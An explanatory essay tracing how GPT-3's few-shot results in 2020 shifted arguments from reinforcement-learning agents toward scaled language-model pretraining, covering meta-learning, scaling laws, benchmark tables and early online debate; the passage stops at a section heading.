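# GPT-3's few-shot learning and the turn from trained agents to scaled pretraining

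## Before 2020: trained agents and pretrained language models as two routes to general capability

GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, presented in May 2020. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text, yet it could attempt tasks as different as translation and arithmetic after a few worked examples in its input. Some researchers argued from this result that the way to build generally capable machines was to train much bigger networks on much more text, rather than to train agents by trial and error in games and simulations, as OpenAI and its London rival DeepMind had been doing for years. It was relevant to work on agents because, before 2020, researchers in both programmes were trying to build a system that picks up new tasks quickly.

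A language model assigns probabilities to text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the network estimates how likely every possible token is to come next, given the tokens before it. Multiplying the estimates along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The text needs no human labels, because the right answer is always the next token in it.

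Pretraining is this exercise done on a large, general body of text before anyone has picked a task. In 2018 and 2019 researchers normally followed it with fine-tuning, a second round of training that adjusts the weights for one task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), who presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wrote that fine-tuning usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task, while a person often needs only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples. They also worried that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset can learn coincidental patterns in that dataset, so that its test score overstates its ability at the task.

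The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and put the task into the prompt, the text the model continues. A prompt might list several English words with their French translations and end with an untranslated English word. The model completes the task if it continues with the French translation. Brown and colleagues call a test zero-shot when the prompt contains only an instruction, one-shot when it adds one worked example, and few-shot when it adds several, typically 10 to 100 in their tests. They use the term "in-context learning" for any improvement that comes from the prompt in this way.

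### The case for trained agents

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and picks an action. Some actions bring a reward, such as a point scored, and training adjusts the agent's weights to make those actions more likely. Most of these agents started from random weights, with no experience of anything outside their game or simulation.

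The case for pursuing general intelligence through trained agents began with a 2007 definition by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter. They proposed that general intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. *DeepMind Lab* (2016) adopted that definition and introduced a 3D training world built on the engine of the shooter Quake III Arena. On this view, a text predictor is an odd place to start because it pursues no goal in any environment. An agent does pursue goals, and the problem is to widen the range of environments in which it can achieve them.

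The second step of the argument was that training in many different worlds would make an agent's skills more general. An agent trained in one maze can succeed by exploiting that maze's quirks. "If you change the colour of the maze, the system is completely lost," the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo told Scientific American (2016). With enough different worlds, the argument went, exploiting quirks would no longer work, and the agent would have to learn general skills.

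OpenAI was as committed to this as DeepMind. OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) announced a platform of that name for "measuring and training an AI's general intelligence" across games, websites and other software, with the agent looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. The aim was a single agent that could use past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, which OpenAI said "would be a major step towards general intelligence" (quoted in Dice Insights' *Taking A.I. to School with OpenAI*, 2016). In *Issue 19* of his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark (2016) took the effort he and his OpenAI colleagues had put into Universe as a sign that competition in the field was moving from static datasets to environments and computation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, told MIT Technology Review that the platform's most important product would be general-purpose learning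 algorithms, which could then be applied to "robotics, natural language processing, and whatever else".

### Learning to learn, within narrow families of tasks

The problem with trained agents was that they learned slowly. In *RL²*, a paper from Berkeley and OpenAI, Duan, Schulman, Sutskever and colleagues (2016) estimated that the best systems of the day needed the equivalent of nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master one Atari game, whereas a human tester had needed two hours. They attributed most of the difference to the human's prior knowledge, since the agent had to learn about the world from scratch each time.

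Their remedy was meta-learning, or learning to learn, which has an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is ordinary training, which slowly changes the weights over many related tasks. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts within a single task using what it holds in memory.

In RL², the training program draws a task at random from a family, such as mazes with a hidden target, and gives the agent several attempts at it. The agent is a recurrent network, whose internal state carries over from step to step. The network receives the view in front of it, its own last action, the reward that followed and a flag marking the end of an attempt. Its internal state persists from one attempt at the maze to the next and resets only when a new maze comes up. Because the outer loop maximises the total reward over all the attempts, it favours weights that make the agent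 search efficiently at first and then head straight for the target. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, explains that the searching follows from this objective, without anyone programming it.

The method did well on small problems. Duan and colleagues tried it on bandit problems, in which a player pulls the arms of several slot machines to find the best one, and the network came close to algorithms designed for them. It fell behind in the hardest case, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, collecting about 439 points on average against 464 for the best method. In small mazes not seen in training, its successful runs shortened from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second, although the agent sometimes lost track of the target and had to search for it again.

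In the same month, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind reported much the same idea in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). One of their tests came from a 1949 study by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who repeatedly offered monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Practised monkeys guessed once and then chose correctly every time. Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with pictures and tested their agent with its weights frozen, using pictures absent from training. Like the monkeys, the agent chose perfectly from the second trial on. This was one-shot learning, but training did not produce it reliably. With the best settings, 43% of runs reached that level. Matthew Botvinick, a co-author, later said of meta-learning that "it's something that just happens" when a system with memory trains by reinforcement on a series of related tasks. Gwern Branwen quotes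 the remark in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3.

OpenAI extended the effect to a physical robot hand, Dactyl. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network entirely in simulation to manipulate the puzzle. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the network controlled the hand. The training kept widening the range of simulated conditions, including the size of the cube and the strength of gravity, so that no fixed way of handling the cube suited all of them. The resulting network adapted during each trial. In simulation, its flips of the cube became about 1.6 seconds faster over a trial, eventually taking around 4 seconds each. It slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory, and when they disabled a finger joint it failed more often at first and then less. On the real hand, using a cube with built-in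 sensors, the best version completed a maximally difficult scramble in two of ten trials.

This adaptation was impressive, but it stayed close to the training tasks. Akkaya and colleagues stated that they trained each network on only one task, so it adapted to the physics of the cube and hand in front of it rather than learning a new task. Wang and colleagues found that the learned procedure fits the family of tasks that produced it. Agents trained on two-armed bandits where one arm's odds revealed the other's did worse when the arms were independent. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) still left the harder tasks to future research. If breadth in the inner loop depends on breadth in the outer loop, someone has to provide a broad range of training tasks, which for agents meant building environments.

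### GPT-2 and the tasks already present in text

Language researchers had the same kind of shortage. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues observed that in meta-learning, each pair of a dataset and a training objective counts as one training example. Systems at the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise, but the two most ambitious attempts to train on many language tasks at once had used only 10 and 17 such pairs.

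Instead of assembling examples of tasks, Radford and colleagues relied on those already in web pages. For example, a writer might quote a French sentence and then give its meaning in English. A network that predicts the English well has, to some extent, translated the French. They speculated that a large enough model would learn to infer and perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. They trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

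Brown and colleagues later described this in the agent researchers' vocabulary, with pretraining as the outer loop and the reading of a prompt as the inner one. Success with prompts could therefore count as evidence about both routes. If ordinary text was varied enough to produce fast adaptation across very different tasks, it supplied the variety that builders of environments had been trying to create by hand. The match is imperfect because a prompt includes its examples, whereas an agent has to find its information. Duan and colleagues considered that learning to explore made their problem harder and richer than learning from given examples.

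In 2019, however, there was little success to argue about. Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 four kinds of task through the prompt alone:

| Task | What the prompt contained | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | The passage and the conversation so far | 55 F1 | 89 for humans |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | Sample questions with answers | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |
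| Summarising news articles | The article, then "TL;DR:" | 21.4 ROUGE | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random |
| English to French | Sample sentence pairs | 5 BLEU | Slightly higher for word-by-word substitution |

F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure, on a scale up to 100, how much the output overlaps with reference answers. Only the CoQA score was respectable, matching or beating three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. But some of it came from crude tricks, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage, and the following year Brown and colleagues reported that it was more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned system. On the factual questions, Alec Radford took the same test and got 14 out of 100, according to a footnote in the GPT-2 paper. Radford and colleagues judged GPT-2's performance on tasks without fine-tuning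 "far from use-able".

There were a few signs that something was going on. Removing the "TL;DR:" cue cost the summaries 6.4 points, so the prompt did steer the model towards a task. GPT-2 also answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest model in the study. And it managed 11.5 BLEU from French into English although the researchers had tried to filter out pages in other languages, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. (They called all these tests zero-shot, even where the prompt contained examples, because the weights never changed. Brown and colleagues introduced their stricter terms partly to clear up that ambiguity.)

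### The scaling law of January 2020

If size was what helped, it mattered how much more size would buy. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, also mostly from OpenAI, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss. Loss is the average prediction error: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token which really came next. With enough data and training, it followed a simple power law in the number of parameters N:

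L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameter count N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and these reductions of about 5% compound. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten for the correct token. For a model a hundred times larger, it gives a loss of 1.62 and a probability of roughly one in five.

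Similar curves held for the amount of data and computing power, some across more than seven orders of magnitude, while the detailed shape of the network hardly mattered. To make the best use of ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model about five times larger and the data only about twice as large. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models of GPT-3's size. The curves had to level off eventually, since text is never fully predictable, and the equations became inconsistent at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, which was still hundreds of times larger than any model in the study.

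The scaling law did not cover performance on tasks. Loss is averaged over every token in a large body of text, so it can fall because a model has learned more facts and phrases, even if the model is no better at using an example it has just read. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on language tasks, though they noted that a smooth curve "can mask major qualitative improvements". Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve with scale as the loss did, because it depends on absorbing many skills into the parameters. In early 2020 this was still a conjecture, and GPT-2 had scored only 4% on Natural Questions. To test the idea, they trained a model with 175 billion parameters, when the largest earlier model they listed had 17 billion.

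## May 2020: what the GPT-3 paper tested and found

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to see how in-context learning changes with size. Strictly, GPT-3 is the largest. All eight closely follow GPT-2's design and can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, a limit called the context window. A token averages about 0.7 of an English word, so the instruction, examples, question and answer together had to fit into roughly 1,400 words.

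Training ran for 300 billion tokens in every case. Because the amount of text was the same, differences between the models come from their size and from the computing power that rises with it. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For the largest model that comes to

6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations.

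A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need 3,640 days, or about ten years, to train the largest GPT-3 model, and under three days to train the smallest. OpenAI trained the models on a cluster of graphics processors that Microsoft provided.

Most of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of it is junk, so Brown and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pages that resemble better sources, kept mostly the pages it rated highly, and removed near-duplicates. This reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 410 billion tokens. They added a larger version of GPT-2's collection of pages linked from Reddit, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. They sampled the better sources out of proportion to their size, so Common Crawl made up 82% of the available tokens but only 60% of the training mix.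 Training went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but used less than half of Common Crawl. About 93% of the words were English.

The training program packed documents into sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the objective was always to predict the next token. Nothing in this procedure was specifically designed to teach a model to use examples, so any benefit from them would have to come from the tasks already present in ordinary text.

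### From prompt to score

The tests covered more than two dozen existing datasets and several new tasks. For each question in a few-shot test, the software drew examples at random from the task's training set, separated them with line breaks and put the question at the end. The model answered each question separately, retaining nothing from earlier ones. Where a dataset had a separate development set, Brown and colleagues used it to compare several numbers of examples, then ran the final test with the number that worked best.

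One of the new tasks was to recover a word after someone had put a random space or punctuation mark between each pair of letters. In outline, a prompt with two examples looks like this:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l = reciprocal
c.a s!i/n.o =
```

The model scores a point if it continues with "casino". The real few-shot prompts had 100 examples, and the test used 10,000 common words of 5 to 14 letters. A person would find this trivial, but a language model works with tokens that usually cover much of a word, so it has to relate the broken-up spelling to tokens that it normally meets whole. The percentages of words recovered were:

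| Parameters | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.4 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| 13 billion | 0.9 | 6.6 | 27.3 |
| 175 billion | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |

Each row gives three points on what Brown and colleagues call an in-context learning curve, which shows performance improving as the prompt gets longer, rather than as training changes the weights, as in an ordinary learning curve. They plotted the curves for this task with and without the written instruction, and found that the instruction helped and that the curves were steeper for larger models. With a single example, the largest model recovered more words than the 13-billion-parameter model did with a hundred.

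Multiple-choice questions needed a different method, since a model generating freely might write something that matches none of the options. The software appended each option to the prompt in turn and computed its probability under the model, usually averaged per token so that long answers were not at a disadvantage. The highest-scoring option counted as the model's answer.

A further correction helped on three datasets. Some phrases are more common than others whatever the question, so Brown and colleagues divided each option's probability by the probability of the same words after a bare "Answer:". The ratio measures how much the question itself raises the probability of each option. For example, one question asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together, with options such as "dry palms" and "palms covered with lotion".

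The three settings sometimes differed in more than the number of examples. In the translation tests, the zero-shot prompt asked in words for a translation, while the one-shot and few-shot prompts put an equals sign between a sentence and its translation. Some of the difference between the zero-shot translation scores and the others may therefore come from the wording of the prompts.

### Facts and translation

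TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions, such as which 20th-century artist painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*. GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up. It got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. The best fine-tuned model under the same restriction, an 11-billion-parameter version of T5 with extra pretraining for question answering, had reached 60.5%. A fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents had reached 68.0%.

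This was probably the paper's best result against specialised systems, but the examples contributed less to it than the term "few-shot" suggests. GPT-3 was ahead of T5 even without any examples. Examples helped the 13-billion-parameter model more, raising its score from 41.8% to 57.5%, a gain of nearly 16 points compared with 7 for GPT-3. The biggest improvement between those two sizes was in the number of questions the model could answer without examples.

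GPT-3 did less well on two other sets of factual questions. On Natural Questions, it scored 14.6% with no examples and 29.9% with 64, compared with 4% for GPT-2 and 36.6% for the fine-tuned T5. On WebQuestions, its score rose from 14.4% to 41.5%, close to T5's 44.7%. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in these sets, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data. If so, the examples helped partly by showing what kind of answer counted as correct.

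GPT-3 translated much better than GPT-2. With 64 sample pairs, it scored 32.6 BLEU from English into French and 39.2 from French into English, compared with 5 and 11.5 for GPT-2. The models differed in more than size, because GPT-3's training set, unlike GPT-2's, deliberately kept pages in other languages. GPT-3 was better at translating into English than out of it, as expected from its training data. In two cases it beat the best supervised result that Brown and colleagues could find, though they suspected they had missed better systems.

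### Arithmetic

For the arithmetic tests, OpenAI generated 2,000 random problems of each type and asked them in plain English, for example "What is 48 plus 76?". Only an exactly correct answer counted. The percentages correct were:

| Problem | 6.7 billion, 50 examples | 13 billion, 50 examples | 175 billion, 50 examples | 175 billion, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
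| Two-digit subtraction | 13.6 | 52.4 | 98.9 | 58.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 34.2 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 1.1 | 9.2 | 94.2 | 48.3 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.2 | 0.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Five-digit addition | 0.0 | 0.1 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 | 19.8 |
| Three one-digit numbers, two operations | 7.6 | 10.0 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

Memorised sums explain very little of GPT-3's accuracy at arithmetic. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and many of GPT-3's wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, a mistake people make when calculating. But accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer, which would not happen to someone who had mastered the method taught in school.

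In the table, accuracy on three-digit addition stays below 1% in every model up to 6.7 billion parameters, then jumps from 8% to 80% between the two largest models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) used this as a leading example of an ability that appears abruptly even though average performance improves smoothly. If this is right, a forecast of a model's average performance is a poor guide to which specific tasks it will be able to do.

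Others have questioned whether the jump is real. The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with partial credit for nearly correct answers and found smooth, predictable improvement. Giving credit only for exact answers can make such improvement look like a jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right 45% of the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right 9% of the time. If its accuracy per digit roughly doubles, to 93%, it will get the whole answer right 80% of the time, about nine times as often.

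The survey rejects that conclusion, arguing that partial credit measures the wrong thing. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 differs by only one token but is wrong by 7,000. The survey also cites other tasks where performance still jumps when the scoring is changed. Both sides have a point, because a skill that improves gradually can still make a model useful for sums rather suddenly. The GPT-3 data cannot show how sudden the change was, because OpenAI trained no model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold gap.

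Oddly, the 13-billion-parameter model did better with one example than with fifty. With one example, it scored 73.0% on two-digit addition and 15.4% on three-digit addition. More examples usually helped in these experiments, but not always, and the size of the jump depends somewhat on which setting one compares.

### Word puzzles, analogies and invented words

Besides removing symbols, the word puzzles included restoring a word whose letters had been rotated ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably") and solving two kinds of anagram. GPT-3 almost never solved these without examples. With 100 examples, it solved 37.9% of the rotated words, 39.7% of the anagrams that kept the first and last two letters in place, and 15.1% of those that kept only the first and last letter. Brown and colleagues took the difference as a sign that GPT-3 was learning the puzzles from the prompt, since such artificial tasks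 are unlikely to appear in web text. They could not confirm this, and they left open how much of few-shot learning involves learning new tasks from the prompt.

No model could reliably reverse a spelled-backward word, such as turning "stcejbo" into "objects". GPT-3 got only 0.4% of these items right with 100 examples. This is strange because reversal follows one fixed rule, while solving an anagram requires a search through possible words. Splitting text into tokens may be part of the reason, but it makes all of the puzzles harder, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

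The analogy test used 374 questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which dropped this type of question in 2005. In a typical question, test-takers choose the pair of words related in the same way as "audacious" and "boldness", and the answer is "sanctimonious" and "hypocrisy". GPT-3 got 53.7% right with no examples, 59.1% with one and 65.2% with 20. College applicants had averaged 57%, and guessing would give 20%. Only the largest model benefited much from the 20 examples. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% without them and 53.5% with them, and the smallest model did worse with them.

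Brown and colleagues also made up words, defined them and had GPT-3 use them in sentences. Given a definition of "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote, "I have a Gigamuru that my uncle gave me as a gift." For "screeg", meaning to swing a sword at something, it formed the past tense "screeghed" and used it in a slightly awkward sentence about people doing this to each other. The paper included every first attempt. But there were only five, with no scoring and no comparison with smaller models, so they are examples of the ability and not a measurement of it.

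OpenAI tested whether people could tell news articles written by GPT-3 from human ones. It gave the model three real articles as examples, followed by the headline and subtitle of a fourth. Without the examples, GPT-3 often treated the headline as a tweet and wrote replies to it. About 80 Americans then judged whether articles of some 200 words were written by a human or a model. They were right 52% of the time for GPT-3, barely better than guessing, compared with 76% for the smallest model and 86% for a deliberately bad model used as a control.

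### Where GPT-3 failed

Some of the failures were on tasks that look easier than an SAT analogy:

| Task | GPT-3, few-shot | Guessing | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiC: does a word have the same meaning in two sentences? | 49.4 | 50 | 76.1 |
| ANLI, round 1: does one statement follow from another? | 36.8 | 33 | 73.8 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 34.0 | 33 | 50.7 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 40.2 | 33 | 48.3 |
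| RACE: high-school English exams | 46.8 | 25 | 90.0 |
| RACE: middle-school English exams | 58.1 | 25 | 93.1 |
| QuAC: a student's questions to a teacher about a text (F1) | 44.3 | n/a | 74.4 |

WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "outfitter" in one about supplying a safari and another about buying boots for a walking holiday. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 55% on the development set but only at chance on the test set, and Brown and colleagues could not find a wording of the task that worked well. In ANLI, the model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is true, false or neither. The item writers chose items that had fooled earlier models. All seven smaller models scored at about chance on all three rounds. GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned system on round 3, though its near-chance result on round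 2 makes this less impressive.

Examples barely changed GPT-3's scores on RACE, adding 1.3 points on the high-school exams and subtracting 0.3 on the middle-school ones. On QuAC, GPT-3 finished 13 points below a much older type of fine-tuned network. But it scored 85.0 F1 on CoQA, up from GPT-2's 55 and within a few points of both people and the best fine-tuned system, so the obstacle was not reading comprehension in general.

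Brown and colleagues noticed that several of the failures involve comparing two pieces of text. They proposed that this happens because GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its internal representation of the first sentence cannot take account of the second. Many fine-tuned systems of the time were bidirectional, meaning they could use the words on both sides of any position. That might help with comparisons, or with rereading a long passage to find a short answer. The explanation is plausible, but they had no bidirectional model of similar size to test it with. It also would not explain their informal observation that GPT-3 struggled with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

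A model may also get a low few-shot score because it lacks the ability being tested, or because it has the ability but fails to apply it under a particular prompt. With no examples, all eight models scored 0% on WiC, although random yes-or-no answers would get half the items right. That result must reflect the form of the models' output more than their grasp of word meanings.

### Which findings were new

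The GPT-3 paper reports results on prediction error, task scores and the benefit from examples. These results have different histories and different amounts of support, but people who cite the paper as evidence for scaling often don't distinguish them.

Prediction error kept falling over another hundredfold increase in computing power, roughly as the scaling law published by Kaplan and colleagues in January had forecast. There was only a slight departure from the trend, which Brown and colleagues described in one place as a possible "slight bending of the curve". On an old collection of newspaper text, GPT-3's uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to choosing among 20.5 equally likely words, down from 35.8 for GPT-2. The run was expensive, and nobody could be sure beforehand that the trend would continue. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated that their equations would become inconsistent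 at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, with a tenfold margin of error. GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so it could already have been past that point.

Task scores also rose with model size, as earlier work had found. Radford and colleagues had tested GPT-2 and three smaller models on several tasks without fine-tuning, and found that scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. The GPT-3 paper extended this pattern to a model about a hundred times larger and to many more tasks. The pattern had exceptions, such as WiC and ANLI. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the zero-shot score fell from 66.2% to 60.5% between the two largest models.

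The newest result was that larger models often benefited more from examples in the prompt. Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that larger models' predictions improved faster over the first tokens of a text, which suggested that they needed less context to pick up a pattern. GPT-2's prompts had sometimes contained examples too, but nobody before Brown and colleagues had systematically varied both model size and the number of examples across a wide range of tasks. Their graph of average accuracy over 42 benchmarks, in which few-shot accuracy rises faster with model size than zero-shot accuracy, is probably the simplest illustration of the claim that larger models are better at learning from a prompt.

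They warned that the graph "should not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself", and the warning deserves attention. The paper's appendix lists only about 42 tests scored by accuracy, so the average has to include the ten arithmetic tests and five word puzzles that OpenAI wrote. Averaging the appendix scores separately for those 15 and for the other 26 gives the following gains, in percentage points, from having a full set of examples instead of none:

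| Parameters | OpenAI's 15 arithmetic and word tests | The other 26 accuracy tests |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.4 | 3 |
| 13 billion | 12 | 7 |
| 175 billion | 25 | 9 |

The benefit of examples grew with model size in both groups, so the finding does not depend on OpenAI's own tests. But the benefit was much smaller outside those tests, and WiC's peculiar score of zero accounts for about two of the final nine points. On several well-known benchmarks, examples hardly mattered at any size. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a short description, GPT-3 scored 78.9% without examples and 79.3% with them.

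A growing benefit also has two possible explanations. Larger models may be better at working out what the examples have in common, or they may have more skills for the examples to bring out. For instance, a model that cannot add will not benefit from seeing fifty sums. Brown and colleagues cautiously described the pattern as "perhaps suggesting that larger models are more proficient meta-learners", and they used "meta-learning" for both possibilities.

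### The limits the paper itself predicted

The reception was warm. When Brown and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, it received an Outstanding Paper award. Yet their own view of where scaling would lead was more qualified than that of some of their readers. They expected that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and thought it possible that GPT-3 was running into them already. (Self-supervised means without human labels.)

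One of their reasons was that the training objective gives every token equal weight. It penalizes a wrong guess about a date or a name no more than an equally wrong guess about a filler word, although the first may ruin an answer. They also thought that useful systems, such as virtual assistants, might be better understood as "taking goal-directed actions rather than just making predictions". A model trained only on text also has no experience of video or of handling physical objects, so it lacks much context about the world.

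Another problem was how much data GPT-3 needed. It could pick up some tasks from a handful of examples, which is closer to how people learn, but only after training on far more text than anyone sees in a lifetime. Duan and colleagues had made a similar complaint about agents that needed weeks of play to master one Atari game. Pretraining had not removed the need for so much data, but one training run could serve many tasks.

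Brown and colleagues suggested that it might help to learn from people what the model should aim for, fine-tune it with reinforcement learning, and train it on images as well as text. They therefore still saw a use for reinforcement learning, the method behind the trained agents, as something to apply to a pretrained model. They concluded only that very large models could be "an important ingredient" in building language systems that adapt to many tasks.

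## Summer 2020: the argument from few-shot learning to scaled pretraining

Brown and colleagues went no further than calling very large models an ingredient. Some of their readers went a good deal further, although at first there were not many of them. OpenAI released the paper with no blog post or press campaign, and Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who publishes as Gwern, thought it had sunk "almost without a trace". His response was *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the fullest statement of the view that GPT-3 should change how people try to build general intelligence. Set out as a list, the argument is:

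1. Picking up new tasks quickly is a mark of general capability.
2. GPT-3 picks up new tasks quickly, although nobody designed it to.
3. Larger models do this better than smaller ones.
4. The curves relating performance to scale had not bent by the time they reached GPT-3.
5. Much larger models were affordable.
6. So scaling up pretraining was the better bet as a route to general capability.

Someone could accept the five premises and still reject the conclusion. The evidence for the premises comes from models that read and write text, but the conclusion covers every kind of capability. "Better" also implies a comparison with other routes, and the GPT-3 paper did not test any.

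### Quick adaptation from varied text

Kyunghyun Cho wrote in *Creating an encyclopedia from GPT-3 using Gibbs sampling* that few-shot learning seemed to fascinate people more than anything else about GPT-3. One reason is that researchers working on agents already treated fast adaptation as a goal. But speed alone proves little, since the RL² agent could find the best of several slot machines within a few hundred pulls and could do nothing else. GPT-3 handled quiz questions, translation, arithmetic and scrambled words with the same weights, so the argument for scaled pretraining has to rest on the range of tasks as much as on the speed of adaptation.

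In his Alignment Newsletter of 3 June 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah called GPT-3 a powerful demonstration of an idea he had long heard suggested, that ordinary training on sufficiently varied tasks could produce general reasoning. He thought language was so diverse that a model must adapt to each passage to predict it well, so training it to predict also trains it to adapt. But he could not see why GPT-3 should need 50 examples of addition to identify the task.

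If GPT-3's ability to learn from examples comes from predicting varied text, a larger network and more text may bring more of it. A mechanism that engineers had built specially for this purpose might have been limited by its design. Gwern uses arithmetic to explain how the ability could grow. A network can probably memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising works best at first. But no network can memorise every sum on the web, so with enough training the general method becomes the more efficient way to predict them. He supposes that training on many slightly different tasks pushes a network towards a general method of learning new tasks in the same way.

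The arithmetic results only partly fit this account, because GPT-3's accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. The phrase "nobody designed it to" also needs some qualification, because OpenAI built GPT-3 partly to find out whether larger models would benefit more from examples.

Examples raised larger models' scores by more than smaller models'. The claim that larger models are better few-shot learners is the best-supported step of the argument, as long as "better" refers only to this larger gain in scores and not to learning more from the examples.

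### Whether the curves had bent

Other laboratories' models, with up to 17 billion parameters, had given Gwern the impression that returns were already falling, and he thought that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify scaling further. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its loss was still close to the forecast.

He overstated how far the loss had fallen. In his figures GPT-3 roughly halved it, from 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73. But the 3.3 is in base-2 logarithms, and the formula that gives 1.73 uses natural ones. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, which makes the fall about a quarter. (Even this is approximate, because the two models trained on different collections of text.)

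The correction helps his argument. He had reasoned that if one fall in the loss had brought so many new abilities, the next might bring as many. Extending the curve to a thousand times more computing power gives a loss of 1.24, a further 28% lower. The next step would be about as large as the last one, whereas he had thought it would be much smaller. He did not claim to know which abilities would come with it, and he knew of nobody else who did.

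In the first few days, much of the disagreement was over how much a trend that both sides accepted mattered. nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger who had worked extensively with GPT-2, wrote *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* in late May and called the new model "just a bigger GPT-2". Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the future of AI, drew the opposite lesson from the same fact. He argued that the GPT-2 paper had in effect predicted that more scale would bring more general abilities, and that this had now happened.

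One commenter in that discussion went from 60% to 90% confident that language models would keep scaling, and from about 20% to 30% confident that some sort of transformative AI was less than five years away. In odds, the first change was from 3:2 to 9:1, a factor of six, and the second was from 1:4 to 3:7, a factor of about 1.7. So this reader found the paper strong evidence that language models scale, but much weaker evidence about what scaling them would lead to.

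Task scores improved less regularly with scale than the loss did. The forum post *Predictions for GPT-N* extrapolates the scores one benchmark at a time and concludes that larger models would probably improve considerably on about half of the tested skills, including TriviaQA, arithmetic and anagrams, and little on the rest.

The LessWrong commenter dxu thought that even a flat curve should not discourage anyone, because several curves, such as the one for the third round of ANLI, had been flat until they suddenly rose. nostalgebraist looked at many of the same graphs and saw noise. It is hard to say who was right, because each curve has only eight models, with a single one at the largest size. But dxu's reply weakens the argument as a whole, because if abilities arrive in jumps, a smooth curve gives no assurance that the abilities needed for general intelligence will arrive at an affordable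 model size.

### What a larger model would cost

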